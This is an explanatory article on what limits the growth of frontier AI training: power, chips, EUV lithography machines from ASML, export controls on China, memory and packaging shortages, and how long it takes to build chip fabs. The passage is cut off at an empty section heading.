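# Physical and institutional bottlenecks on frontier AI

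## What makes a bottleneck physical or institutional

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that build and run these models need huge numbers of specialised chips, factories to make them, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. They also need permissions and agreements, such as planning consents, grid connection agreements, export licences and contracts with suppliers. At any time, at least one of these is scarce enough to limit the use of the rest. The source of the scarcity matters to anyone who wants to speed up or slow down AI development, because laws of physics, factory shortages and rules last for different lengths of time and differ in who, if anyone, can change them.

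### Models, chips and units

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters in short pieces called tokens. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last one produces a prediction, typically of the next token. During training, an algorithm compares the predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model for users, called inference, requires additional chips.

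Processing power for AI is usually called compute. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, still the industry's standard reference chip, performs about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) of them per second at 16-bit precision. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP. They performed 4 × 10²⁵, because chips in a large cluster are idle part of the time, often while they wait for data from one another. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks such figures, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Larger runs may well exist, since the leading companies disclose little.

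The industry sizes data centres by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. An H100 with its share of cooling and networking needs about 1,700 watts, so Meta's cluster needed 27 million watts. A gigawatt could power nearly 600,000 such chips. Epoch AI equates a gigawatt with the electricity use of around a million US homes.

### The sorting test

A bottleneck is the input in shortest supply relative to need, so that more of any other input adds nothing. Suppose a developer has chips that would draw 3 GW, a power supply of 2 GW and permission to build 1 GW of data centres. It can run only 1 GW, and neither more chips nor another power station would change that. If the planning authority drops its limit, the developer can reach 2 GW once the halls are built, at which point power becomes the bottleneck. Removing the limit therefore adds 1 GW, half of what someone looking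 only at the idle chips would have predicted.

The same arithmetic applies to restrictions. A rule that capped this developer's chips at 2.5 GW would have no effect today, and might look pointless or harmless. It would start to limit the developer once it got the permits and the power.

An *institutional limit* comes from law, licence, contract, custom or organisation, and a decision could lift it. Many other limits are *capacity limits*: the machines, factories or stocks do not exist yet, and money can supply them only after years of building. A chip plant, for instance, takes three to five years, according to Bengio and colleagues. A *natural limit* comes from the laws of nature or mathematics, and no amount of money or time removes it. People often call both capacity and natural limits "physical", which is accurate but groups limits that may be gone by 2030 with permanent ones.

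In any particular case, it also helps to ask who can lift the limit, how fast they can do it, and whether someone outside the rule-maker's reach can get round it.

Whether a bottleneck is physical or institutional can depend on whose limit it is. Epoch AI's 2024 study of AI's growth gives an example. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre campus in Pennsylvania. Two utilities wanted to hold it to 300, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid. The limit on the disputed 660 megawatts looks purely institutional, since the reactors run either way and a ruling could release the power without any construction at the plant. But somebody else would then have to do without that electricity or build a replacement. The ruling would give Amazon more power without increasing the country's total supply.

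Most real limits are partly physical and partly institutional, and market concentration is especially hard to classify. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim explains why suppliers hesitate when an AI company asks them for many times more. He says TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that fabricates most advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built a factory and could not keep it about 80% busy. Makers of gas turbines are similarly reluctant after a decade of flat sales. Because there are only a handful of suppliers, one firm's caution limits the capacity available to everyone. No law forbids these firms to expand, but even if a board decided to do so this week, or a government guaranteed the orders, the new capacity would still arrive years later.

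Unwritten know-how is also hard to classify as physical or institutional. The limit looks institutional because a change in contract or visa rules could free an experienced engineer to join a rival, but the rival would still need years to train the engineer's new colleagues. Both problems arise in classifying the limit that EUV machines, which print the finest chip patterns, place on advanced chip output.

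### The latency wall

Natural limits are rare in this field. The best candidate is the latency wall, a minimum duration for training that extra chips cannot shorten.

Developers split training data into batches. The network passes a batch forward through all its layers, then backward to work out how each weight should change, and then the weights change. A layer cannot start until the layer before it has finished, and a batch cannot start until the previous one has updated the weights. Extra chips can share the work inside a layer or a batch, but the queue stays. So:

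training time ≥ (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × layers × delay per layer

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, measured a minimum time of about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for one matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a layer, on an Nvidia A100 chip. Sharing the result among eight chips in one server takes about 9.2 microseconds more. Epoch AI counted four such multiplications in a row per layer, each done forward and backward. These eight steps of 13.7 microseconds add up to about 110 microseconds per layer for every batch.

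These delays hardly matter for present training runs, because the multiplications take far longer, but they start to matter when the number of batches becomes enormous. Epoch assumed a nine-month run, a batch of 60 million tokens (rumoured to be GPT-4's), a delay of 120 microseconds and the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has 700 trillion parameters and needs 14 quadrillion tokens, for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would process about 230 million batches one after another, in a tenth of a second each. Chips spread over many servers wait longer for each other, about 400 microseconds per layer in Epoch's example, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty, and for batches that grow with the model, Epoch estimated that the limit lies between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

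Why not just use bigger batches? Each batch gives an estimate of the direction in which the weights should move, and a bigger batch gives a less noisy estimate. Once the estimate is good, averaging over still more data adds little. The formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work is:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum possible progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91%, so using ten times the data per step less than doubles the speed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that training at the largest batch the hardware permits can leave a developer worse off than using a smaller one. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also finds diminishing returns in the later stage of training, when a model learns from rewards.

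The position of the wall depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows, and the evidence on that is imprecise. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the one-sixth power of training compute, and mention a rival estimate of about one third. *Power Lines* (2025) links it instead to the number of training tokens, and cites a fit for a 302-million-parameter model in which it grows with the 0.47 power of the tokens. Extrapolated to 14 quadrillion tokens, that fit would give a critical batch of roughly 900 million tokens, fifteen times Epoch's 60 million. Under Epoch's other assumptions, the ceiling rises with about the 1.5 power of batch size, so it would be more than fifty times higher. Such a long extrapolation is weak evidence, but it suggests that the wall could be much further off than the central estimates imply.

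This limit is only partly physical. Light travels just 300 metres in a microsecond, so some delay between chips is unavoidable, but the rest of the limit depends on engineering and training methods. Larger servers or more direct connections between chips would cut the delay, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that better interconnects can increase run size more than a hundredfold. Beyond that, they think developers would need either new algorithms that tolerate larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. The range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² reflects the hardware and methods of 2024.

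The latency wall is also a bottleneck in the strictest sense, because adding chips to a cluster limited by latency doesn't help at all, whereas more chips still help when network bandwidth is the limit, though by less and less.

### Forecasts to 2030

Latency was one of four constraints Epoch AI examined in 2024, when it studied whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each, Epoch estimated the supply one developer could obtain and the largest run it would allow. The last column of the table below shows the sorting test applied to the results.

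| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Capacity, partly institutional |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Capacity |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Capacity, partly institutional |
| Latency | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Closest to natural |

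Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint and chips the next tightest. A run 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 GW, because Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long.

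These ceilings forecast what developers would get under the rules and plans of 2024, not what limits would remain if the rules changed. Epoch based its power estimate on utilities' own growth plans, which already allow for grid delays and politics. It thought that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could have much more power within three to five years. It also assumed that competition would leave any one company with 10% to 40% of the power and chips available for AI. That share is an institutional limit, even though it is part of a physical estimate. If the companies or a government pooled these resources, the largest run could grow by a factor of 2.5 to 10 without any new chips, unless something else became scarce first.

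Bengio and colleagues similarly judged in February 2026 that training compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting "hard limits" in energy, chips or data. They note that the recent trend of fivefold growth a year would give about 3,000-fold by then. The gap between the figures is odd, since 125-fold is three years of that trend and 3,000-fold is five. They stress that investment might not last and that evidence on real-world constraints is limited. Their agreement with Epoch is not much of an independent check, because they draw on Epoch's data and one of them works there.

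The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months.

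Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts a single frontier run at about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute. The compute used in frontier runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and installed compute 2.3-fold, so the share was roughly doubling each year. At that pace, it would pass 25% in early 2029. Epoch's 2024 study took a similar share as the likely maximum for one company.

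Epoch AI tentatively estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they went on quadrupling their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold around 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry builds more. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

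## Lithography machines for advanced chips

Chipmakers print the finest layers of most leading AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine in commercial use and expects to ship about 65 of its standard type in 2026. Its production capacity limits how many machines chipmakers can get, and the Dutch government bars all EUV exports to China. Lifting either limit would do little to ease the other, though discussions of AI chips often conflate them.

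### How an EUV machine works

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. Light carries a pattern from a mask, effectively a stencil, onto the wafer and changes the coating wherever it lands. The factory then etches away or adds material according to that pattern, cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip factories and data centres, counts about 70 printed layers on a "3 nm" wafer, 20 of which need EUV. The "3 nm" label names a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.

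EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. To produce it, a generator inside the machine releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Laser pulses flatten each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects. Both air and glass absorb this light, so the whole path lies in a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, but reflects only about 70% of the light, so ten in a row would pass on less than 3%. A more powerful source therefore leads fairly directly to shorter exposures and more wafers an hour.

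The mask is also a mirror. The optics shrink its pattern fourfold and project it onto a patch of the wafer measuring 26 by 33 mm. The mask and wafer sweep in opposite directions during each exposure, then stop and move on to the next patch. This happens dozens of times per wafer, at accelerations that Patel puts at about nine times gravity. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath to within about 3 nm. Because the errors of the moving parts add up, most of them must be accurate to less than a nanometre.

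### Resolution and repeated exposures

The finest pattern a machine can print follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature here is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as mask design, lighting angle and coating quality. For evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and factories usually work somewhat above that.

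| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature at k1 = 0.3 | Feature at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, standard ("low NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| EUV, newest ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

Immersion machines, which are older and widely used, shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the lens's numerical aperture above 1, which is impossible in air. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, but EUV machines print features only three and a half times smaller, because their mirrors focus a much narrower cone of light and so have a lower numerical aperture.

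The floor on k1 is a natural limit, but it applies only to a single exposure. To make 18 nm lines with an immersion machine, a factory can print every other line with one mask and the lines between them with a second. With four masks it could in principle reach 9 nm, which is finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. Another method is to print lines once, grow a thin wall on each side of every line, and then remove the original lines, so that the walls form two lines for each one printed.

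These methods take more time and equipment and ruin more chips. Each extra exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measurement, and has to line up with all the others. If each of the 20 EUV layers on Patel's wafer took four immersion exposures instead, the wafer would need 130 exposures rather than 70. If each of the 60 extra exposures ruined 0.5% of the chips, together they would ruin about a quarter of them.

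ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in July that memory makers were replacing repeated exposures with single EUV exposures because these cost less, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an automated transcript. Fouquet has a commercial interest in this claim, but his customers' orders support it. He also said on the call that the newer High NA machines have to mature before they beat standard EUV combined with repeated immersion exposures, although Intel already uses High NA for some of its processors.

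Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, suggested that 7 nm factories, which can use the older machines, might relieve a shortage of EUV by supplying another 50 or 100 GW of AI chips. Dylan Patel thought this possible if compute became valuable enough, but he expected a heavy loss of performance. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and a tenth of that between racks. Spreading the same work over more and weaker chips therefore slows it down. As evidence he cited two Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell, whose performance differs two- or threefold in raw arithmetic but about twentyfold in serving some models. Both are made with the same generation of factory technology, as he acknowledged, so the example shows how much chip and network design matter. Designers could carry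 some of those improvements, though not all, back to 7 nm.

### Machines per gigawatt

Patel's best-known estimate is of how many gigawatts of AI chips EUV machines can support. He calculates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity built with Rubin, the Nvidia generation due in late 2026, needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, counting one exposure as a pass over the whole wafer, so the 3 nm wafers require 1.1 million. The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

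He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year. Dividing 2 million exposures by that gives 3.4, which he rounds to three and a half machines per gigawatt per year.

Patel estimated that 250 to 300 EUV machines were already in use. He expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. If all these machines made only AI chips, they could supply 200 GW worth of chips a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of wanting a gigawatt a week by 2030, about a quarter of that output.

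This ceiling is far above present use. By the same calculation, the machines in place in March could have supported 70 to 85 GW a year, while Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026. Most of the remaining capacity makes chips for phones, computers and other uses, and AI companies can outbid the buyers of those chips. Patel expected EUV machines to become the tightest constraint only towards 2030, once chipmakers had built the factory space to put them in.

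The number of machines is probably the firmest part of the 200 GW figure. ASML's plans already exceed Patel's forecast, but if its output kept growing by 30% a year until 2030, the total would be about 840 to 890 machines, which would raise the ceiling to only 240 to 255 GW.

The output of each machine matters more, and Patel deliberately ignored improvements in it. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) specifies 260 wafers an hour for a new model, and about 330 by 2031 with a 1,000-watt light source. Those rates assume a lighter exposure than many real layers need, so they are not directly comparable with Patel's 75. Still, if the real average doubled to 150, the same 700 machines could supply 400 GW.

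The number of exposures needed per gigawatt could rise, since ASML reports that both processors and memory need more lithography with each generation. At 3 million exposures per gigawatt instead of 2 million, the ceiling would drop to about 135 GW. The ceiling is on gigawatts rather than computing power, so if Rubin's successors do more arithmetic per watt, the same 200 GW will train larger models.

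### ASML's capacity

ASML raised its plans twice in 2026 and still fell behind its orders. In April it expected to ship at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 in 2026, planned a 30% increase to roughly 85 in 2027, and was studying another 30% increase to roughly 110 in 2028. It gave the same percentages for immersion machines, from a base of about 130. Finance chief Roger Dassen described 85 as the balance between what customers wanted and what suppliers could manage.

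That balance lasted three months, until Fouquet said in October that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and ASML was looking for ways to expand capacity beyond the 30% increase for 2028. Chipmakers sometimes order more than they need when they fear a shortage, so the gap may be smaller than the orders imply. ASML also confirmed that it would raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*).

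Higher prices for EUV machines will do little to reduce demand from AI companies. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion and that the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add little more than 2% to the cost of the data centre, even if the whole increase were charged to a single year's chips.

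The extra money also cannot produce many more machines at short notice. The light sources come from San Diego, the moving stage that holds the mask from Connecticut, and the optics and wafer stage from Europe, each through its own long supply chain. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart and flies it to the customer in many loads. Reassembling and testing it there takes months.

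The mirrors may be the hardest part to make in greater numbers. Zeiss, a German optics company, is the only supplier, and ASML's annual report for 2025 named Zeiss's capacity as a limit on output, according to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026). Patel roughly estimates that Zeiss makes about a thousand of these mirrors a year, with probably fewer than a thousand people, all highly specialised. A tiny flaw in the curve or the coating makes a mirror useless. Zeiss broke ground on an expansion in May 2022, and staff moved into a new office building there in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). The project adds about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) reported that Frank Rohmund, who runs the chip division, was confident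 in August that Zeiss could keep up with demand, but that was before ASML's October warning.

Some of the scarcity came from caution. Patel says that AI companies know how much they need, Nvidia orders slightly less, and suppliers further down the chain build capacity for even less because they remember earlier slumps. In March he expected ASML to reach 100 machines a year by 2030. Four months later ASML, now more confident of demand and backed by orders, was studying 110 for 2028, and Fouquet said that it could fit both 30% increases into its existing clean rooms.

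The next increases may be slower. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, and if that takes as long as the Zeiss site, it will contribute little before 2030. Better machines will help sooner. Dassen said that the 2027 shipments, with 30% more machines, would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, because ASML will have stopped making its slowest current model. Upgrades to machines already in factories are quicker still. In a video interview published with ASML's July results (ASML, 2026), he said that many upgrades are mainly software, so customers get the extra output almost at once.

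### The export licence

ASML needs a Dutch export licence to ship EUV machines to China. The Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has withheld the licence since 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. Since September 2023 the more advanced immersion machines have also needed a licence, and a year later the Dutch extended the requirement to two older immersion models that the United States had already restricted. American rules apply to ASML partly because its machines contain American parts, including the light source. Since October 2022 the United States has also barred its companies and citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence.

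These controls are selective. ASML still expected China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion, with the growth coming mainly from factories that make less advanced chips.

Dutch export licensing determines whether China can buy EUV machines, but the number ASML can build depends on mirrors, light sources and skilled assemblers. If the Dutch government licensed sales to China tomorrow, a Chinese buyer would have to outbid another customer or wait, because ASML was close to fully booked for 2027 by July. Ten machines diverted to China could eventually support about 3 GW of AI chips a year there, but capacity elsewhere would fall by about the same amount, leaving the world total unchanged. Similarly, a ruling in Amazon's favour over the Pennsylvania reactor would have redirected electricity without adding to the supply. If ASML tripled its output but the export restrictions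 stayed in place, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would get more machines and China would still get none.

The shortage of EUV machines probably makes the ban on selling them to China easier to keep. As long as ASML can sell every machine elsewhere, the ban costs it little revenue. If capacity caught up with demand, or AI investment slumped, the ban would cost ASML more, and the company would have a stronger reason to lobby for Chinese sales.

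### China's own machines

The control also gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own versions of the machines they cannot buy. They still depend heavily on imports. According to Patel, all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity runs on ASML's older DUV machines. At 7 nm, Chinese factories make up for the lack of EUV with repeated exposures, and Huawei joins two chips in one package to increase performance.

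*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that by mid-2026 China had begun producing immersion machines of its own design, with limited commercial use to follow. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the rate at five a year, compared with ASML's 130, and described a Chinese EUV prototype that had not yet made any chips. In October Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a prototype EUV light source. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Even if it meets that schedule, it would still need the mirrors, the stages and a way to make all the parts work together.

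*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source performs far below commercial requirements, and that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to convince Washington that its restrictions are futile. He says China celebrated a 193 nm machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their funding. All this is good reason to discount the publicity, but weaker evidence about how fast the engineering is progressing.

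Patel is more confident. He expects China to make DUV machines entirely from its own parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark". Going from five a year to 100 would mean more than doubling output every year for four years, though his figure may include simpler DUV machines, which would make this easier. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and took another five to seven years to reach mass production. If China took as long from its present prototype, it would reach mass production between 2031 and 2033.

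Neither Patel nor the Korean specialists expect China to produce EUV machines in quantity before 2030, but they differ over the early and middle 2030s. Patel thinks China could close much of the gap by 2035 because it has more engineers on the problem and is more willing to spend, though he stresses that forecasts that far out are very uncertain. Even a machine slower and less reliable than ASML's might make the Dutch licence less effective, if the Chinese government were prepared to pay more for each chip.

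## Chip factories, memory and packaging

One kind of factory makes an AI chip's processor, another makes its memory, and a third joins them in a single package. In 2023 packaging was the scarce step. By late 2026 all three steps were in short supply, and the price of a common memory chip had risen more than fivefold in a year. Building another chip factory and bringing it to full output takes three to five years, and permits account for only a small part of that time.

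### From wafer to module

A chip factory, or fab, puts a processor wafer through thousands of steps to make separate chips called dies. A wafer has room for only about 60 dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and some will have defects. Nvidia's newest AI processors each combine two dies close to this maximum size.

The processor needs memory that can deliver model weights fast enough to keep it busy. Ordinary memory chips (DRAM) sit too far away and have too few connections. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking DRAM dies. The memory maker grinds the dies thinner than a sheet of paper, runs vertical copper connections through them and bonds 8, 12 or 16 of them on top of a base die, which exchanges data with the processor. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer in a 12-layer stack had a 99% chance of being good, 89% of stacks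 would work; at 97%, 69% would.

The last step is packaging. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Packaging is far simpler than making the chips, as Patel points out, so TSMC can expand it sooner. But a failure at this stage wastes a finished processor and several good memory stacks.

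### How the shortage moved

In September 2023 TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said the shortage was in packaging, not chips. TSMC could meet about 80% of the demand for CoWoS, and he expected to close the gap in about 18 months. HBM ran short next. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, said in May 2024 that it had sold all its output for that year and almost all of 2025's. Electricity and data centre space became the main constraint in 2025, and by Patel's account chips became the main constraint again in 2026.

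His explanation is that AI companies had been taking over factory capacity from phones and PCs, which used to be the main market for advanced chips. In March he thought little of that capacity was left to take. Phone and PC shipments have since fallen by about 20%, so some was probably still available.

TSMC's 3 nm output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026 but was still short of demand, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, a year of that output would be enough for 38 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips if nobody else used it, but phone makers and designers of server processors use it too. Early, binding orders strongly influenced how much each customer got. Nvidia committed before its rivals, and when Google asked for more, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

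Packaging capacity was also tight again. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, said in July that packaging was limiting his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all still short in September.

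The memory shortage is easiest to see in prices. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a standard part in PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The article also cites the market research firm Counterpoint, which found that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier. Despite the higher prices, the quantity of memory shipped in the quarter rose by only about 4%.

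The memory shortage began with HBM and other premium products but had spread to virtually every type of memory by June (Han, 2026, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*). One reason is that AI agents rely more on general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint puts the average DRAM price at about $2 per gigabit, up from between 20 and 30 cents, with the newest HBM heading towards $4. Micron, a US memory maker, said in 2024 that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5. At that ratio and those prices, a wafer of ordinary memory brings in about 50% more revenue than a wafer of HBM. AI chip companies may have to pay more for HBM just to stop memory makers from switching back to ordinary memory.

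Memory prices were still rising in the fourth quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a forecast of another 10% to 15% increase for conventional DRAM. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reports that industry sources also expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. Factories don't lose half their capacity in a few months, so a fall of that size would mostly mean that makers were holding memory back or reserving it for particular customers.

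### Construction in Taiwan and the United States

TSMC took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona fab from the start of construction to volume production, compared with a little over two years for a fab in Tainan, Taiwan. The two are useful to compare because the company and most of the machinery are the same. TSMC announced the Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in the first half of 2021, moved in the first machines in December 2022 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024. It began building the Tainan fab in January 2018, planned to start moving in machines about a year later, and reached volume production in the first half of 2020.

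The Arizona building therefore took perhaps half a year longer to put up, and its machines took most of a year longer to install and get working. TSMC blamed a shortage of workers experienced in installing such equipment. A slump in chip sales in 2023 also gave it less reason to hurry.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used an industry database of about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The worldwide average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days.

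| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average US fab project took 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, when the average was 642 in Taiwan and 675 in China. The US had only 22 projects in the 2010s, so one or two very slow ones could have raised its average noticeably. Size does not seem to explain the gap, because none of the US fabs were in the largest class, which can start 100,000 or more wafers a month.

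VerWey used these figures to argue for faster permits, but they are weak evidence because his count starts when construction does, after a company has obtained the permits it needs to begin. Permits needed during construction could explain some of the nine-month difference from Taiwan, but most of it probably has other causes.

Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, has published estimates that include the earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives them in months:

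| Stage | United States | Taiwan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction starts | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Construction | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 38 | 19 | 19 |

Exyte's construction times are shorter than VerWey's, perhaps because Exyte counts only until handover and VerWey counts until production. The gap after construction starts is fairly similar in both, at 11 months in Exyte's figures and nine in VerWey's.

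Taiwanese crews build fabs faster partly because they work around the clock. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Semiconductor Digest. At 170 hours a month per worker, 35 million hours would occupy about 8,600 people for 24 months, or nearly 16,000 for 13 months. Taiwanese builders also have more experience. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail found in Western ones, because the builders do this work every day. In the United States, large-scale fab construction had stopped for more than 20 years, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, so few builders there know how to do it.

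Cost is a smaller obstacle. Blaschitz said that construction costs about twice as much in the West, while Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the difference at 50% or more. But equipment makes up over 80% of the total investment and costs about the same everywhere, so the total is only about 20% higher.

As a rough estimate, permits account for four to eight months of the 19-month difference, or about 20% to 40%. Exyte combines permits with design, which also takes longer when builders need more detailed drawings, so the estimate assumes that design explains between none and half of the eight months of the gap that arise before construction. Most of the rest comes from labour, suppliers and working hours. Some of those causes are institutional too, since a contract or a local rule can prevent night work.

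The 19 months that a fab takes in Taiwan are the best guide to how long one would take under even the most favorable rules. Engineers then ramp up production by raising output and cutting the share of defective chips, which takes another one to two years, Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A US fab would therefore need 50 to 62 months from first design to full output. Cutting permits and design to Taiwan's six months would save eight months, about 15%.

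### The environmental exemption

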